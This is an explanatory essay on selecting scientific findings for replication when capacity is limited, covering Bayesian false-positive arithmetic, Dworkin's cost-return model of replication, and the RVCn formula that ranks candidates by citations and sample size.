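# Choosing Which Scientific Findings to Replicate When Only a Few Can Be Checked

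## Replication and the shortage of capacity for it

Replication means repeating a study with new data, using the same or closely similar methods, to see whether the finding recurs. It drew wide attention in the 2010s, after several attempts to repeat well-known results went badly. Amy de Bruïne and two colleagues describe two of these attempts in *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). In 2012, scientists at the drug company Amgen reported that they could repeat the main results of only six of 53 breakthrough papers on cancer and blood diseases. Three years later, the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, reported that about 40 of 100 psychology studies gave similar results when repeated.

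Researchers publish millions of papers a year and replicate very few of them. Anyone with the capacity for replication (money, people, equipment and time) must therefore choose a few findings from many. Choosing well depends on knowing what a replication can show and how likely a finding is to be true before anyone tries to replicate it.

### Reproduction, robustness checks and replication

Replication is one of three checks on a published result, and researchers have long used the names for them inconsistently. The Center for Open Science ran "Reproducibility Projects" that in fact collected new data, as it acknowledges in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). It has since settled on definitions close to these:

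- **Reproduction:** rerunning the original analysis on the original data to see whether the reported numbers come out.
- **Robustness check:** analysing the original data in other defensible ways to see whether the conclusion survives.
- **Replication:** repeating the study with new data to see whether the finding recurs.

A famous psychology study illustrates all three. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that people who held an expansive "power pose" had more testosterone and less of the stress hormone cortisol than people who held a contracted pose. Those in the expansive pose also took more risks with money and felt more powerful. The study had 42 participants.

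To reproduce it, an analyst would run the same tests on the data from those 42 people and compare the output with the printed figures. This catches coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping, which *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, lists as the causes of failure. Reproduction requires the data, and only 24% of the 600 papers in that study's sample had data available.

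A reproduction cannot catch a questionable choice of analysis, because it repeats the choice. Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author* reprints a statement in which Carney later described one such choice. Two standard tests of the risk-taking result gave p-values of .052 and .05, and the team reported the .05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and by convention researchers treat .05 as the cut-off.) A reproduction would produce the same .05, so the paper would pass.

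Robustness checks address this weakness. Credé and Phillips (2017), in *Revisiting the Power Pose Effect*, reanalysed the original data while varying the rule for excluding outliers, the definition of the outcome and the control variables. Whether the pose appeared to affect testosterone and cortisol depended heavily on these decisions. Other studies have the same problem. In one large international project, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of data from 100 published studies, and conclusions could shift dramatically with the analyst (Max Planck Institute, *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*). But a robustness check still uses the same 42 people. If the high-power group happened to include people whose testosterone was rising anyway, that rise may appear in some analyses and not in others, but none can reliably distinguish it from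 a real effect of the pose.

Replicating a study requires new participants. FORRT's *Power Posing*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts, of which two failed and one gave a mixed result. In the mixed one, from 2015, the expansive pose made people feel more powerful but had no significant effect on hormones or behaviour. In one of the failures, the expansive pose reduced feelings of power. Carney wrote in her statement that she no longer believed the effect was real.

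Replication can also miss errors, as an example from her statement shows. Participants learned right after the gambling task whether they had won, and winning is known to raise testosterone. Only people who gambled could win, so if the pose led more people to gamble, the extra testosterone might have come from winning and not from the posture. A replication that copied this procedure could find the same rise in testosterone without revealing that the explanation was wrong.

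A single failed replication does not settle whether the original finding is true. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, point out that a replication can miss a real effect by chance, through an unnoticed difference in the participants or setting, or through a mistake in carrying out the protocol. A replication is better treated as evidence that raises or lowers the probability that the finding is true.

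### The probability that a significant finding is true

How far it moves depends on where the probability started, and a short calculation gives a starting point. It needs three quantities:

- The **prior probability** is the probability that the finding is true, judged before the study in question. For a batch of hypotheses, it is the share that are true.
- The **significance threshold** is the p-value below which researchers declare an effect, usually 5%. It is also the share of false hypotheses that will pass the test by luck.
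- **Power** is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Larger samples give more power.

*Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* works through an example with 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true (a prior of 10%). With 80% power, tests detect 80 of the true effects. With a 5% significance threshold, they also flag 45 of the 900 false hypotheses.

| | Effect exists | No effect | Total |
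|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not significant | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A reader who sees only the significant results sees 125 findings, of which 80 are true. That is 64%, well short of the 95% that people often infer from a 5% threshold. In general, true positives make up a share *prior × power* of all hypotheses, and false positives make up a share *(1 − prior) × threshold*. Dividing the true positives by all the positives gives:

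**probability that a significant finding is true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × threshold)**

For the example, this is (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64.

The probability is sensitive to both the prior and the power. It drops to 40% if power falls to 30%, which is common in published neuroscience. If power stays at 80% but 40% of the hypotheses are true, it rises to 91%. With a prior of 1%, it falls to 14%. Priors can be this low in fields that search widely for effects. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

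The same formula can be used to calculate how much a replication changes the probability that a finding is true. For the finding with a 64% chance of being true, the new prior is 64%. If a replication with 80% power succeeds, the probability rises to about 97%. If it fails, the probability falls to about 27%, so the finding could still be true. The replication has a 53% chance of succeeding (0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.05), so the share of such findings that replicate would be lower than the share that are true.

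*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made the formula widely known. It added terms for bias and for competing teams, and concluded that under most study designs a claim is more likely to be false than true. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but objected that the proof was partly circular. Ioannidis's model assumes that no study, however good, can supply more than modest evidence, and the low probabilities follow from that assumption.

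The basic arithmetic holds despite this objection, but it depends on the prior, and researchers hardly ever have a valid figure for that, according to *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*. A p-value of .005 carries a 3.4% risk of a false positive if the prior is 50%, but 24% if the prior is 10%.

The simple version also treats all significant results alike, although a p-value of .049 is much weaker evidence than one of .0001. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculated that researchers who claim a discovery at p = .05 will be wrong at least 30% of the time. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates that findings that only just pass the usual thresholds generally have quite a low probability of replicating in a study the same size as the original, in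 all three literatures it covers.

Finally, the formula treats every hypothesis as either true or false, an assumption that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines. Real effects vary in size, and a power pose might raise testosterone by an amount too small to matter. The formula is more useful for comparing candidates for replication (such as a surprising result from a small study and an expected one from a large study) than for calculating exact probabilities.

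### How little gets replicated

Pittelkow, Field and colleagues (2023), in *The process of replication target selection in psychology*, cite estimates that researchers replicate around 1% of studies in psychology and the social sciences, though they caution that the rate is hard to estimate. The output of new psychology studies has grown exponentially for a century. Two members of their team wanted to replicate work in social neuroscience, and even when they considered only brain-imaging studies from the previous ten years, they had more than 2,000 candidates. Funding is also scarce. The Dutch Research Council (NWO), a pioneer in funding replications, could support only about 10% of the proposals it received.

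*Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) found that the proportion of published replications in that field had stayed small and stable over seven years. It also found that many researchers replicate studies in their own work and never publish the results. Some of the apparent shortage is therefore due to replications going unpublished, and a funder may unknowingly pay for a check that somebody has already done. FLoRA, the largest attempt to compile a record of replications, holds just over 2,100 pairs of original and replication studies. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, who describe it in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, say that it is neither comprehensive nor representative.

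Replications are scarce partly because they are expensive. The clearest recent evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. From 1,500 eligible papers, teams started replications of 198 and completed 164, and Tyner and colleagues name time and cost as the main limit on which ones went ahead. About half of the social-science papers tested replicated. The programme began in 2019, according to Constructor University, and published its main results in 2026. It involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026), although many of them worked on reproductions and robustness checks.

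A good replication often costs more than the study it repeats. Published effects tend to be overestimates, so a replication team has to plan for a smaller effect, which requires a larger sample. The sample needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect size. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% power takes about 123 participants, while detecting one of 0.10 takes about 780. In SCORE, the median sample was 206 in the original studies and 545 in the replications. The added cost varies greatly by method, since an extra participant in an online survey requires only a small fee, while one in a brain-imaging study requires scanner time and staff.

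Researchers also have little incentive to take on the expense. Cobey, Moher and colleagues surveyed 1,630 biomedical researchers for *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (2024). Of these, 83% thought it would be harder to get funding to reproduce a study than to do a new one, and two-thirds felt that their institution valued new research over replication. Only 7% of the people invited responded, and they may care more about the subject than their colleagues do, but their answers fit the funding figures.

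AI systems can now generate hypotheses, run analyses and write up results quickly and cheaply, so the number of findings to check can grow much faster than the number of researchers. The cost of replications that need new participants, animals or laboratory time does not fall as fast, so the share of findings that anyone can check is likely to shrink.

### Three aims, three ways of choosing

When capacity is scarce, the choice of which findings to replicate depends on what the replications are for. Pittelkow and colleagues describe current selection as haphazard and often poorly motivated. Part of the problem is that people who fund or run replications may want quite different things from them.

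One aim is to correct the claims that matter most. This means ranking claims by how much depends on them and how doubtful they are, then checking the highest-ranked first. Power posing would have ranked high in the early 2010s, when it was famous and the evidence for it came from 42 people. It would rank much lower today, because another failed replication would change few minds. Dana Carney, who led the original study, came to regard further work on the topic as a waste of resources.

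Another aim is to measure how reliable a field is, which calls for a random sample. Suppose a funder replicates the 20 most doubtful findings in a field and 15 fail. The funder learns little about the field beyond those 20 findings, because it picked them for looking weak. Random selection avoids this bias but is a poor way to correct important errors. A random draw of 20 findings from 1,000 will include, on average, fewer than one of the 20 most influential.

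The last aim is to deter careless work by making researchers expect that someone may check it. Here too the choice should involve chance, since authors who know that only highly cited papers get checked can be careless in minor ones without risking a check. A random survey can use papers that are ten years old, but a random audit can influence only authors who knew about it before they did the work, and only if failing has consequences for them. An audit also needs more checks in a larger field. A random sample of 100 findings estimates a field's replication rate to within about 10 percentage points whether the field has produced 1,000 findings or 100,000. But the same 100 checks give each finding a one in ten chance of being checked in the smaller field and a one in a thousand chance in the larger one.

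A funder can pursue more than one of these aims with a single budget if it decides in advance how much capacity to give each and records how it chose every target. Otherwise, hand-picked targets will end up in the estimate of the field's reliability and distort it.

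## Dividing money between replication and new research

Money spent on replication can't be spent on new research, and some scientists argue that replication costs too much to be routine. In *The Costs and Benefits of Replications*, a summary of a commentary he wrote with Coles and three other researchers, Lakens (2018) replied that such claims mean little unless someone quantifies them. High cost alone doesn't rule out replication. Nobody is likely to build a second Large Hadron Collider to check the first, so the one at CERN has two detectors, which separate teams use to replicate each other's work. Lakens wanted both sides of the debate to say how high the chance that a finding is false must be for replication to be worthwhile. If many published findings are false, replications stop researchers from building on them, but if most predictions hold up, researchers learn more by extending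 the work.

Jordan Dworkin estimated the value of replication in biomedicine in *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He concluded that replicating a typical paper is a much worse use of money than new research, but replicating a recent, influential and doubtful paper can be several times better.

### How Dworkin's model works

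In this model, a replication pays off by stopping other researchers from spending effort on a false lead:

**return = (chance of overturning the finding × effort saved if it is overturned × cost of a new paper) / cost of the replication**

Effort is measured in papers. A return of 1 means that each dollar spent on replication frees a dollar for other research, so the two uses are equally good. If the return is below 1, the money is better spent on new research.

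To estimate the chance that a replication overturns a finding, Dworkin starts from 110 reports collected by the Institute for Replication, a group that rechecks published work. His colleague Matt Clancy judged that about 3.5% of the reports fully overturned the original paper's conclusions and another 16.5% substantially weakened them. Counting all the overturned papers and half the weakened ones gives 3.5 + 8.25 = 11.75%, which Dworkin reports as about 11%. He prefers this to the failure rates of around 50% found in large replication projects, because some of those replications failed for harmless reasons such as chance or differences in experimental skill.

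**Future citations.** The median paper in medicine or biology collects about 50 citations in its first 15 years, a paper at the 95th percentile about 600, and one at the 99th more than 1,300. A replication can affect only future citations. On average, 2.5% of a paper's citations arrive in the first year, 7.5% in the second, and about 12% in each of the next three.

Dworkin assumes that citations fall by 10% in the first year after a failed replication and settle at 35% below their expected level a few years later.

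**Share of citations that matter.** Many citations could be removed without changing the paper that contains them. Dworkin uses a survey that asked researchers how much their references had influenced their work. For a paper with 50 citations, about 7.5% of the citing papers depended on it for a core part, and 2% depended on it for the whole project. Both shares are somewhat higher for heavily cited papers. Dworkin assumes that removing the influence would redirect 25% of a study in the first group and 85% in the second. Preventing one citation therefore redirects, on average, 0.075 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.036 of a paper.

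A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, pays about $2.4 million over four years and produces roughly eight papers, or $300,000 per paper. For replications, the best figure comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which spent an average of $52,574 per paper. That figure leaves out some administration and donated supplies, so Dworkin rounds it up to $75,000, a quarter of the cost of a new paper.

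A typical paper published three years ago that will collect 50 citations in all has already received about 22% of them. If a replication overturns the finding, the drop in citations removes roughly a fifth of the lifetime total, or 10 citations, which saves 10 × 0.036 = 0.36 of a paper. The chance of this happening is 11%, so the expected saving is 0.11 × 0.36 × $300,000, or about $12,000. The replication costs $75,000, so the return is 0.16.

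Dworkin gives two other cases, also three years after publication. The savings below follow from his published returns and costs.

| | Typical paper | Influential, somewhat doubtful | Very influential, doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected citations over 15 years | 50 | 200 | 600 |
| Chance of being overturned | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| Effort saved if overturned (papers) | 0.36 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Expected saving | $12,000 | $102,000 | $583,000 |
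| Return | 0.16 | 1.36 | 7.77 |

### Which numbers matter most

The return is a product, so doubling the chance of failure doubles it and doubling the replication's cost halves it. In practice, differences in return depend most on the numbers that vary most widely. Expected citations vary the most, since a paper at the 99th percentile has more than 25 times as many citations as the median paper. The chance of failure might range from a few percent to 50% or more.

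Delay also lowers the return. In the middle case, waiting until six years after publication cuts it from 1.36 to 0.71, which turns a good investment into a bad one. In the last case, replicating a year earlier and cutting the cost to 20% of a new paper's raises the return from 7.77 to more than 11. According to IFP, grant agencies often take one to two years to get from an idea to a payment, so even a replication chosen as soon as the original appeared would come out two or three years after it.

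The assumed cost of a replication may be too low for some fields. Replicators can skip much of the design work and the false starts that a grant pays for, but they often need far more data. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, calculate that a replication of a result that only just reached significance needs about ten times the original sample to have 90% power to detect an effect half the original size. If a replication cost as much as a new paper, all the returns in the table would be a quarter as large, and only the last would stay above 1.

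Poor reporting also adds to the cost. The cancer biology team planned to repeat 193 experiments and found that the original papers described none of them in enough detail to repeat. Stuart Buck, who had funded the project while working at a foundation, writes in *We Should Do More Direct Replications in Science* (2024) that it took longer, cost more and completed fewer experiments than its leaders had proposed.

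The chance of failure is the most disputed number. In a comment on Buck's newsletter, the Good Science Project, a reader named Alex pointed out that the 11% comes from reproductions and robustness checks, which a false finding can pass. He argued for the usual 50%, which would raise the return from 0.75 to 3.4 with the model's other settings at their defaults. The social-science replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* support a figure near 50%.

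Dworkin replied that a replication can miss the significance threshold without giving anyone a good reason to stop building on the original. He conceded that 11% might be too low for laboratory science. He also warned against pairing a 50% failure rate with a high citation count, because influential papers may be more reliable than average. With a 50% failure rate and the median 50 citations, the return is only about 0.7, so replicating typical papers does not quite cover its cost even on this pessimistic view of the literature.

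### From single papers to a budget

At his confirmation hearing, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., suggested that the NIH spend at least 20% of its budget, or almost $10 billion a year, on replication. Dworkin's estimate is far smaller. He simulated a population of papers with a median of about 55 citations and an average 11% chance of being unreliable. A minority of the papers were well above both figures. He assumed that replications would appear four years after the originals. About 10% of the papers had a return above 1, 7% above 1.5, and 5% above 2.

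He took 1.5 as a reasonable cut-off. The NIH spends about $39 billion a year on research grants, which pays for 130,000 papers at $300,000 each. About 9,000 of them would exceed the cut-off, and replicating those at $75,000 each would cost $675 million, or 1.4% of the agency's total budget. A cut-off of 1 would raise the share to about 2%, and a cut-off of 2 would lower it to about 1%.

This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the NIH could tell which 9,000 papers to choose. In the simulation, each paper's future citations and chance of failure are known. A real funder would have to guess both, so it would spend some of the money on papers with low returns.

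So little is now spent on replication that the exact percentage hardly matters yet. IFP estimates that biomedical researchers carry out only 20 to 40 explicit replications a year. Buck has proposed giving replication 0.1% of the NIH and National Science Foundation budgets, or at least $50 million a year. At Dworkin's prices, this would pay for fewer than 700 replications, so a funder could choose only the most promising candidates. The first $50 million is therefore much easier to justify than the full $675 million.

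### Whether researchers respond to failed replications

If researchers ignored failed replications, the return on replication in this model would be zero, no matter how doubtful the finding was. The evidence on how researchers respond to failed replications is mixed.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations to 228 psychology papers before and after they failed to replicate. They estimated that the failures reduced citations by 14% on average, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the reduction grew with time. Taken at face value, their main model implies a reduction of about a third after three years, which is close to Dworkin's 35%. But they didn't compare these papers with a control group. Psychologists were losing confidence in many older findings and methods during this period, so some of these papers might have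 lost citations anyway.

Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, collected 204 replicated economics papers, 111 of which the replicators considered refuted. They matched as many as they could to unreplicated papers of the same age with nearly the same citations each year, and found no evidence that refuted papers lost citations. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, also found little sign that citations adjusted after 95 replications from the large 2015 psychology project. In a larger analysis now under way, *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler (2026) are using the FLoRA database to track citations after failed replications in many fields, again with matched comparison papers.

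Dworkin's 35% is therefore at the optimistic end of the evidence. A constant 14% drop would roughly halve his returns, to about 0.7 in the middle case and 4 in the last one. But citation counts may understate the response. Some papers cite a finding to criticise it, and a researcher about to base a project on a result has more reason to look for replications than one who only mentions it in an introduction. If the citations that disappear are mostly from researchers who would have based projects on the result, a small drop could save a lot of effort.

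Many researchers probably never see the replication. *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?* (Coupé, Logchies and Reed, 2024) examined 428 replications in economics, which received an average of 3.2 citations a year, while the originals received 35 over the same period. In the median pair, the replication had about a ninth as many citations as the original.

This does not mean that replicating is bad for a researcher's career, because the studies people choose to replicate are often famous. A fairer comparison is with other papers the same authors or journals could have published instead. Compared with these papers, replications received anywhere from 51% fewer citations to 227% more, depending on the comparison group and on whether Coupé and colleagues used means or medians. Most replications were cited somewhat less than their counterparts, but a sizeable minority were cited more.

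Retraction reduces citations much more than a failed replication does. Coupé and Reed cite two studies in which retracted biomedical papers lost 65% and 69% of their yearly citations compared with similar papers. This is partly because a retraction is a much stronger sign that something is wrong. But journals also mark retractions on the original paper's web page, which they rarely do for failed replications.

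### Old papers and public attention

In *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, an exchange with Dworkin, Buck objected to treating the 35% drop as fixed, because he thinks funders can change it. The NIH could add replication results to the original study's entry in PubMed, its database of biomedical papers, and press journals to do the same. It could also mark down grant applicants who cite a study without mentioning that it failed to replicate. Dworkin agreed that the drop could be larger, but he had used 35% because any new programme would have to start from current habits.

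Others are already trying to draw more attention to replications. *Making Replications Count* describes a browser extension from FORRT, which runs the FLoRA database. The extension shows known replications beside search results. FORRT has also registered a randomised trial of notifying preprint authors about replications. If measures like these doubled the drop in citations after a failed replication, they would double the return on each one, probably for much less money than doubling the number of replications.

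Buck also objected to the emphasis on new papers. A 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease, now thought to be fraudulent, has more than 3,600 citations, and 414 of them date from 2021 or later. He argued that even these counts understate its influence, because once a paper has founded a line of research, people cite the later papers in that line. Hundreds of those later papers may be based on a mistake without citing the paper it came from.

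Dworkin answered that the model penalises papers whose influence is mostly in the past, whatever their age. For the Alzheimer's paper, assuming a 33% chance of failure, it gives a return of 9 for a replication ten years after publication. The return would have been 39 after five years and 59 after three. (These figures benefit from hindsight, since nobody could have known in 2009 that the paper would collect 3,600 citations.)

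Dworkin also thought that an old and well-established finding is harder to dislodge. Buck's second example supports this. Ellen Langer's 1975 paper on the "illusion of control", the tendency to overestimate one's influence over chance events, failed to replicate in 2021 in a study with more than 10,800 participants. The replication has been cited 42 times in four years, while the original is still cited about 200 times a year. Dworkin suggested that when later papers have taken over from the original, it may be better to replicate those, because researchers who trust them will not change course when the original fails to replicate. Buck accepted most of this.

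### The value of confirming a finding

Another reader of the exchange objected that the model gives no value to a successful replication. Success can be very informative. Holzmeister and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2015 psychology project that success raised the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 98%, while failure lowered it to 6%.

Dworkin leaves confirmation out because most researchers build on a finding without waiting for a replication, so confirming it would not change what they do. This is reasonable for ordinary follow-up work in a university laboratory, but less so when someone is waiting for better evidence before acting, such as a drug company that might start a trial or a health agency that might change its guidelines. In those cases a confirmation could be worth more than a refutation, and the funder needs to work out what each result would lead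 people to do.

The model also leaves out harm beyond wasted research. Dworkin's IFP paper mentions the DECREASE trials, fraudulent studies that made a harmful pre-surgery treatment look beneficial and may have contributed to tens of thousands of deaths. The formula would count only the research effort spent following them up, so it can greatly understate the value of replicating findings that doctors or governments act on.

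The model assumes that any finding that fails to replicate is false. Some true findings will fail by chance, so the model overstates the value of replication. Suppose that 11 of 100 findings are false and that replications have 90% power. About 10 of the false findings will fail, but so will about 9 of the 89 true ones, so almost half of the failures will discredit true findings. If a third of the findings are false, only about one failure in six will do so. This is another reason to concentrate on doubtful findings, and to repeat a surprising failure before acting on it.

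Even a mistaken or puzzling failure to replicate can teach something. Buck describes two laboratories, on opposite coasts of the United States, that spent about a year getting inconsistent results from the same breast cancer experiment. After visiting each other, they discovered that how fast they stirred the tissue samples could change the outcome, which nobody in the field had known.

### Replicating everything or only what attracts interest

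Dworkin compares replications with new studies one at a time. Two groups of theorists have instead modelled whole research communities to study the effects of different replication policies.

Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, used simulations to compare two policies. In the first, researchers replicate every significant result before publishing it. In the second, they publish immediately, and the community replicates only the results that interest it, mostly those in the top tenth by citations. Each simulated community ran 100 initial experiments, with 9% of the possible effects real and 80% power. These experiments produce about 12 significant results (0.80 × 9 true ones and 0.05 × 91 false ones), so replicating all of them takes about 12 more experiments, while replicating only the interesting ones takes one or two.

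Both policies discovered the same number of true, interesting effects, so the ten or so extra replications were wasted on results that nobody cared about. The waste grew when a good theory guided the experiments, because more of them succeeded and needed replicating. In the most extreme such case, replicating everything required nearly 40% more experiments. Waiting for interest was still better when the simulated researchers used questionable methods to get significant results.

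The result depends on readers treating unreplicated findings as provisional. The simulation includes the cost of experiments but not the harm done when people build on a false result before anyone tries to replicate it. Lewandowsky and Oberauer acknowledge that people often believe published results even after a retraction, and that this is especially dangerous with clinical trials. They propose that journals publish new findings provisionally, with a ban of perhaps a year on citing them or covering them in the media. Researchers who successfully replicated a finding would become co-authors, and findings that failed to replicate would be publicly withdrawn. No field works like this now, and without such rules the case for publishing before replicating is weaker.

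McElreath and Smaldino (2018), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, modelled how much replication improves what a community knows. Researchers in the model either test a new hypothesis or replicate a published one. Each hypothesis has a score, which is its published positive results minus its published negative ones. Under favourable conditions (10% of new hypotheses true, 80% power and 5% false positives), most hypotheses with a score of two are true, so one successful replication is enough. When only one new hypothesis in 1,000 is true, with 60% power and 10% false positives, a hypothesis needs a score of five or more before it is probably true.

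More replication had little effect on how trustworthy a given score was. It mainly increased the number of hypotheses that reached a high score. Replicating promising but uncertain hypotheses, instead of choosing at random, similarly brought more true hypotheses to high scores, but a hypothesis with a score of three was about as likely to be true as before. The share of new hypotheses that were true and the rate of false positives mattered most. So in a field that tests many hypotheses that are unlikely to be true, with methods that often produce false positives, a funder may do more good by paying for better theory and stricter study designs than by paying for replications.

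Lewandowsky and Oberauer's advice to wait until a finding attracts interest seems to conflict with Dworkin's advice to replicate early. One of Buck's readers also complained that replicating new papers would waste money on work that might never matter. The timing of citations mostly resolves this disagreement. An average paper collects only about 10% of its citations in its first two years, so a funder loses little by waiting that long to see which papers become influential. After that, about 12% of the citations accrue during each year of delay. The best time to choose a target is therefore soon after its influence starts to show, and the funder then needs a team that can start quickly.

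## Ranking candidates by influence, uncertainty and cost

Dworkin's model shows whether a replication is worth its cost, but someone first has to estimate the paper's future citations and its chance of failing to replicate. A funder with thousands of candidates needs a quicker way to choose which ones to assess in that much detail.

Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, proposed a general rule of replicating the claim whose replication would most increase expected utility, meaning the usefulness of what people know. Three members of the team later turned this rule into a formula, RVCn, which uses only a paper's citations, age and sample size. The formula is quick and transparent, but so crude that it is mainly useful for drawing up a shortlist of similar studies.

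### Value times uncertainty

The model describes each claim with two numbers. Its *value* is how much it matters to know whether the claim is true. Its *uncertainty* is 0 when people are sure that the claim is true, or sure that it is false, and 1 when they think both equally likely. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, one way to calculate uncertainty is:

**uncertainty = 1 − 2 × |0.5 − p|**

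A finding with a 64% chance of being true, like the significant findings in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, has an uncertainty of 1 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.72.

In this model, what people know about a claim is worth value × (1 − uncertainty). A replication that reduces the uncertainty therefore brings a gain of:

**gain = value × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after)**

We can't know how much uncertainty will remain after a replication until it is finished. Isager and colleagues therefore assume that the replication would remove all of it. The gain is then value × uncertainty, which they call the claim's **replication value**.

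Real replications always leave some doubt. For the finding with a 64% chance of being true, a replication with 80% power would reduce the uncertainty from 0.72 to about 0.29 on average, which is about 60% of the possible reduction. These shortfalls don't bias the ranking as long as their size is unrelated to the findings' replication value.

A replication would remove hardly any uncertainty if it repeated a flaw in the original design, for example by copying the power pose study's gambling task. A funder therefore has to judge both how uncertain the finding is and how much the planned study would reduce that uncertainty.

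The model and Dworkin's formula seem to score findings that are almost certainly false differently. Dworkin's formula favours a high chance of failure, while the model gives such findings a low score because little uncertainty remains. The difference depends on whose uncertainty counts. If specialists have privately given up on a finding but other researchers still build on it, a replication could prevent a lot of wasted work. If everyone has given up on it, the finding has little future influence, and Dworkin's formula also gives it a low return.

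Researchers already use value and uncertainty to explain why they chose a study to replicate. Isager read 85 replication reports, 68 of which gave a reason for the choice. Of those, 52 mentioned value, 51 mentioned uncertainty, and only four mentioned low cost or feasibility. However, cost probably ruled out many studies before anyone wrote a report.

### A formula based on citations and sample size

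To rank papers in practice, a funder needs measures of value and uncertainty that are easy to collect. Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, measure value by how often other papers cite a study and uncertainty by how many participants it had.

**Value.** They estimate value from citations, assuming that researchers tend to cite the work that influences their decisions. As in Dworkin's model, only future citations matter, and total citations predict these poorly when papers differ in age. A nine-year-old paper with 90 citations and a three-year-old paper with 30 have both averaged 10 a year. The formula therefore divides citations by the paper's age plus one year. The added year lets it work for papers less than a year old.

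**Uncertainty.** A study's standard error shows how imprecisely it has measured an effect. It equals the standard deviation (the spread of the measurements) divided by the square root of the sample size, *n*. Papers do not always report the standard deviation, so the formula assumes it is the same for every candidate and uses 1/√n as the uncertainty term.

Multiplying the two gives:

**RVCn = citations / (age in years + 1) × 1/√n**

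The full version also lets the user weight citations, for example to adjust for fields whose papers have longer reference lists. This adjustment can remove real differences in value. Cancer research produces nearly four times as many papers as research on skin conditions, perhaps because society cares more about cancer, and cancer papers may be cited more for the same reason.

Suppose that a funder is comparing two candidates. The costs below are invented for illustration.

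| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 120 | 300 |
| Age in years | 5 | 14 |
| Citations / (age + 1) | 20 | 20 |
| Sample size | 40 | 400 |
| **RVCn** | **3.16** | **1.00** |
| Cost of replication | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| **RVCn per $10,000** | **0.32** | **1.00** |

B has more citations in total, but the two papers are cited at the same rate. Their RVCn scores differ only because B's sample is ten times as large, which lowers its score by a factor of √10, or about 3.16.

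### Dividing by cost

RVCn leaves out cost, and including it can reverse the ranking. If A is a brain-imaging study and B an online survey, replicating A might cost ten times as much as replicating B. B would then have about three times as much replication value per dollar. A would still rank higher only if replicating it cost less than 3.16 times as much as replicating B.

This calculation works only if A is about three times as valuable to replicate as B. Isager and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper that replication value can rank candidates but cannot show that one is twice as important as another. If A costs ten times as much as B, B is still a reasonable choice, because A would have to be more than ten times as valuable to beat it. When the costs are closer, the funder should treat the result as a rough guide.

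The cost of a replication also depends on how much uncertainty the funder wants to remove. Recruiting more participants or running a pilot study first makes the result more informative but adds to the cost. Cost estimates for different candidates are comparable only if each is for a study large enough to give a useful answer.

### From a score to a choice

Isager and colleagues do not recommend replicating whichever study has the highest RVCn. They use the score in one step of a four-step procedure:

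1. **Gather candidates.** Collect the studies relevant to the funder's or team's interests, and leave out any that the team could not replicate.
2. **Score them.** Calculate RVCn for every candidate, taking all the citation counts from the same database.
3. **Inspect the top group.** Read the highest-scoring papers and judge their value, their uncertainty, the likely cost of a replication and how much it would reduce the uncertainty.
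4. **Select a target.** Choose the best candidate, or inspect the next group if none is suitable.

The third step should catch papers with misleading scores, such as those cited for a new method rather than for the finding. Before the final choice, the team should decide what result would count as a failure, for example by naming the smallest effect that would matter. A replication that cannot rule out a meaningful effect may not be worth running.

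The inspection should include a search for earlier replications. FORRT runs a free Replication Atlas, where users can look up a study or paste in a reference list to check every paper on it. Its plug-in for the reference manager Zotero marks papers in a user's library that have known replications. FORRT's *Browse the FLoRA Replication Atlas* listed 4,406 original findings in August 2026, each with at least one replication or reproduction. The database is incomplete, so someone may have tried to replicate a finding even if a search turns up nothing.

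If a candidate has already been replicated, the formula uses the combined sample size. For example, if someone had already replicated candidate A with 360 people, the total would be 400, and A's score would fall from 3.16 to 1.00. The team has to get the sample size from the replication itself, because FLoRA does not contain statistical data, according to FORRT. The team needs to read the replication anyway, because FLoRA includes studies that tested the same hypothesis with different methods, and because RVCn falls by the same amount whether the replication succeeded or failed.

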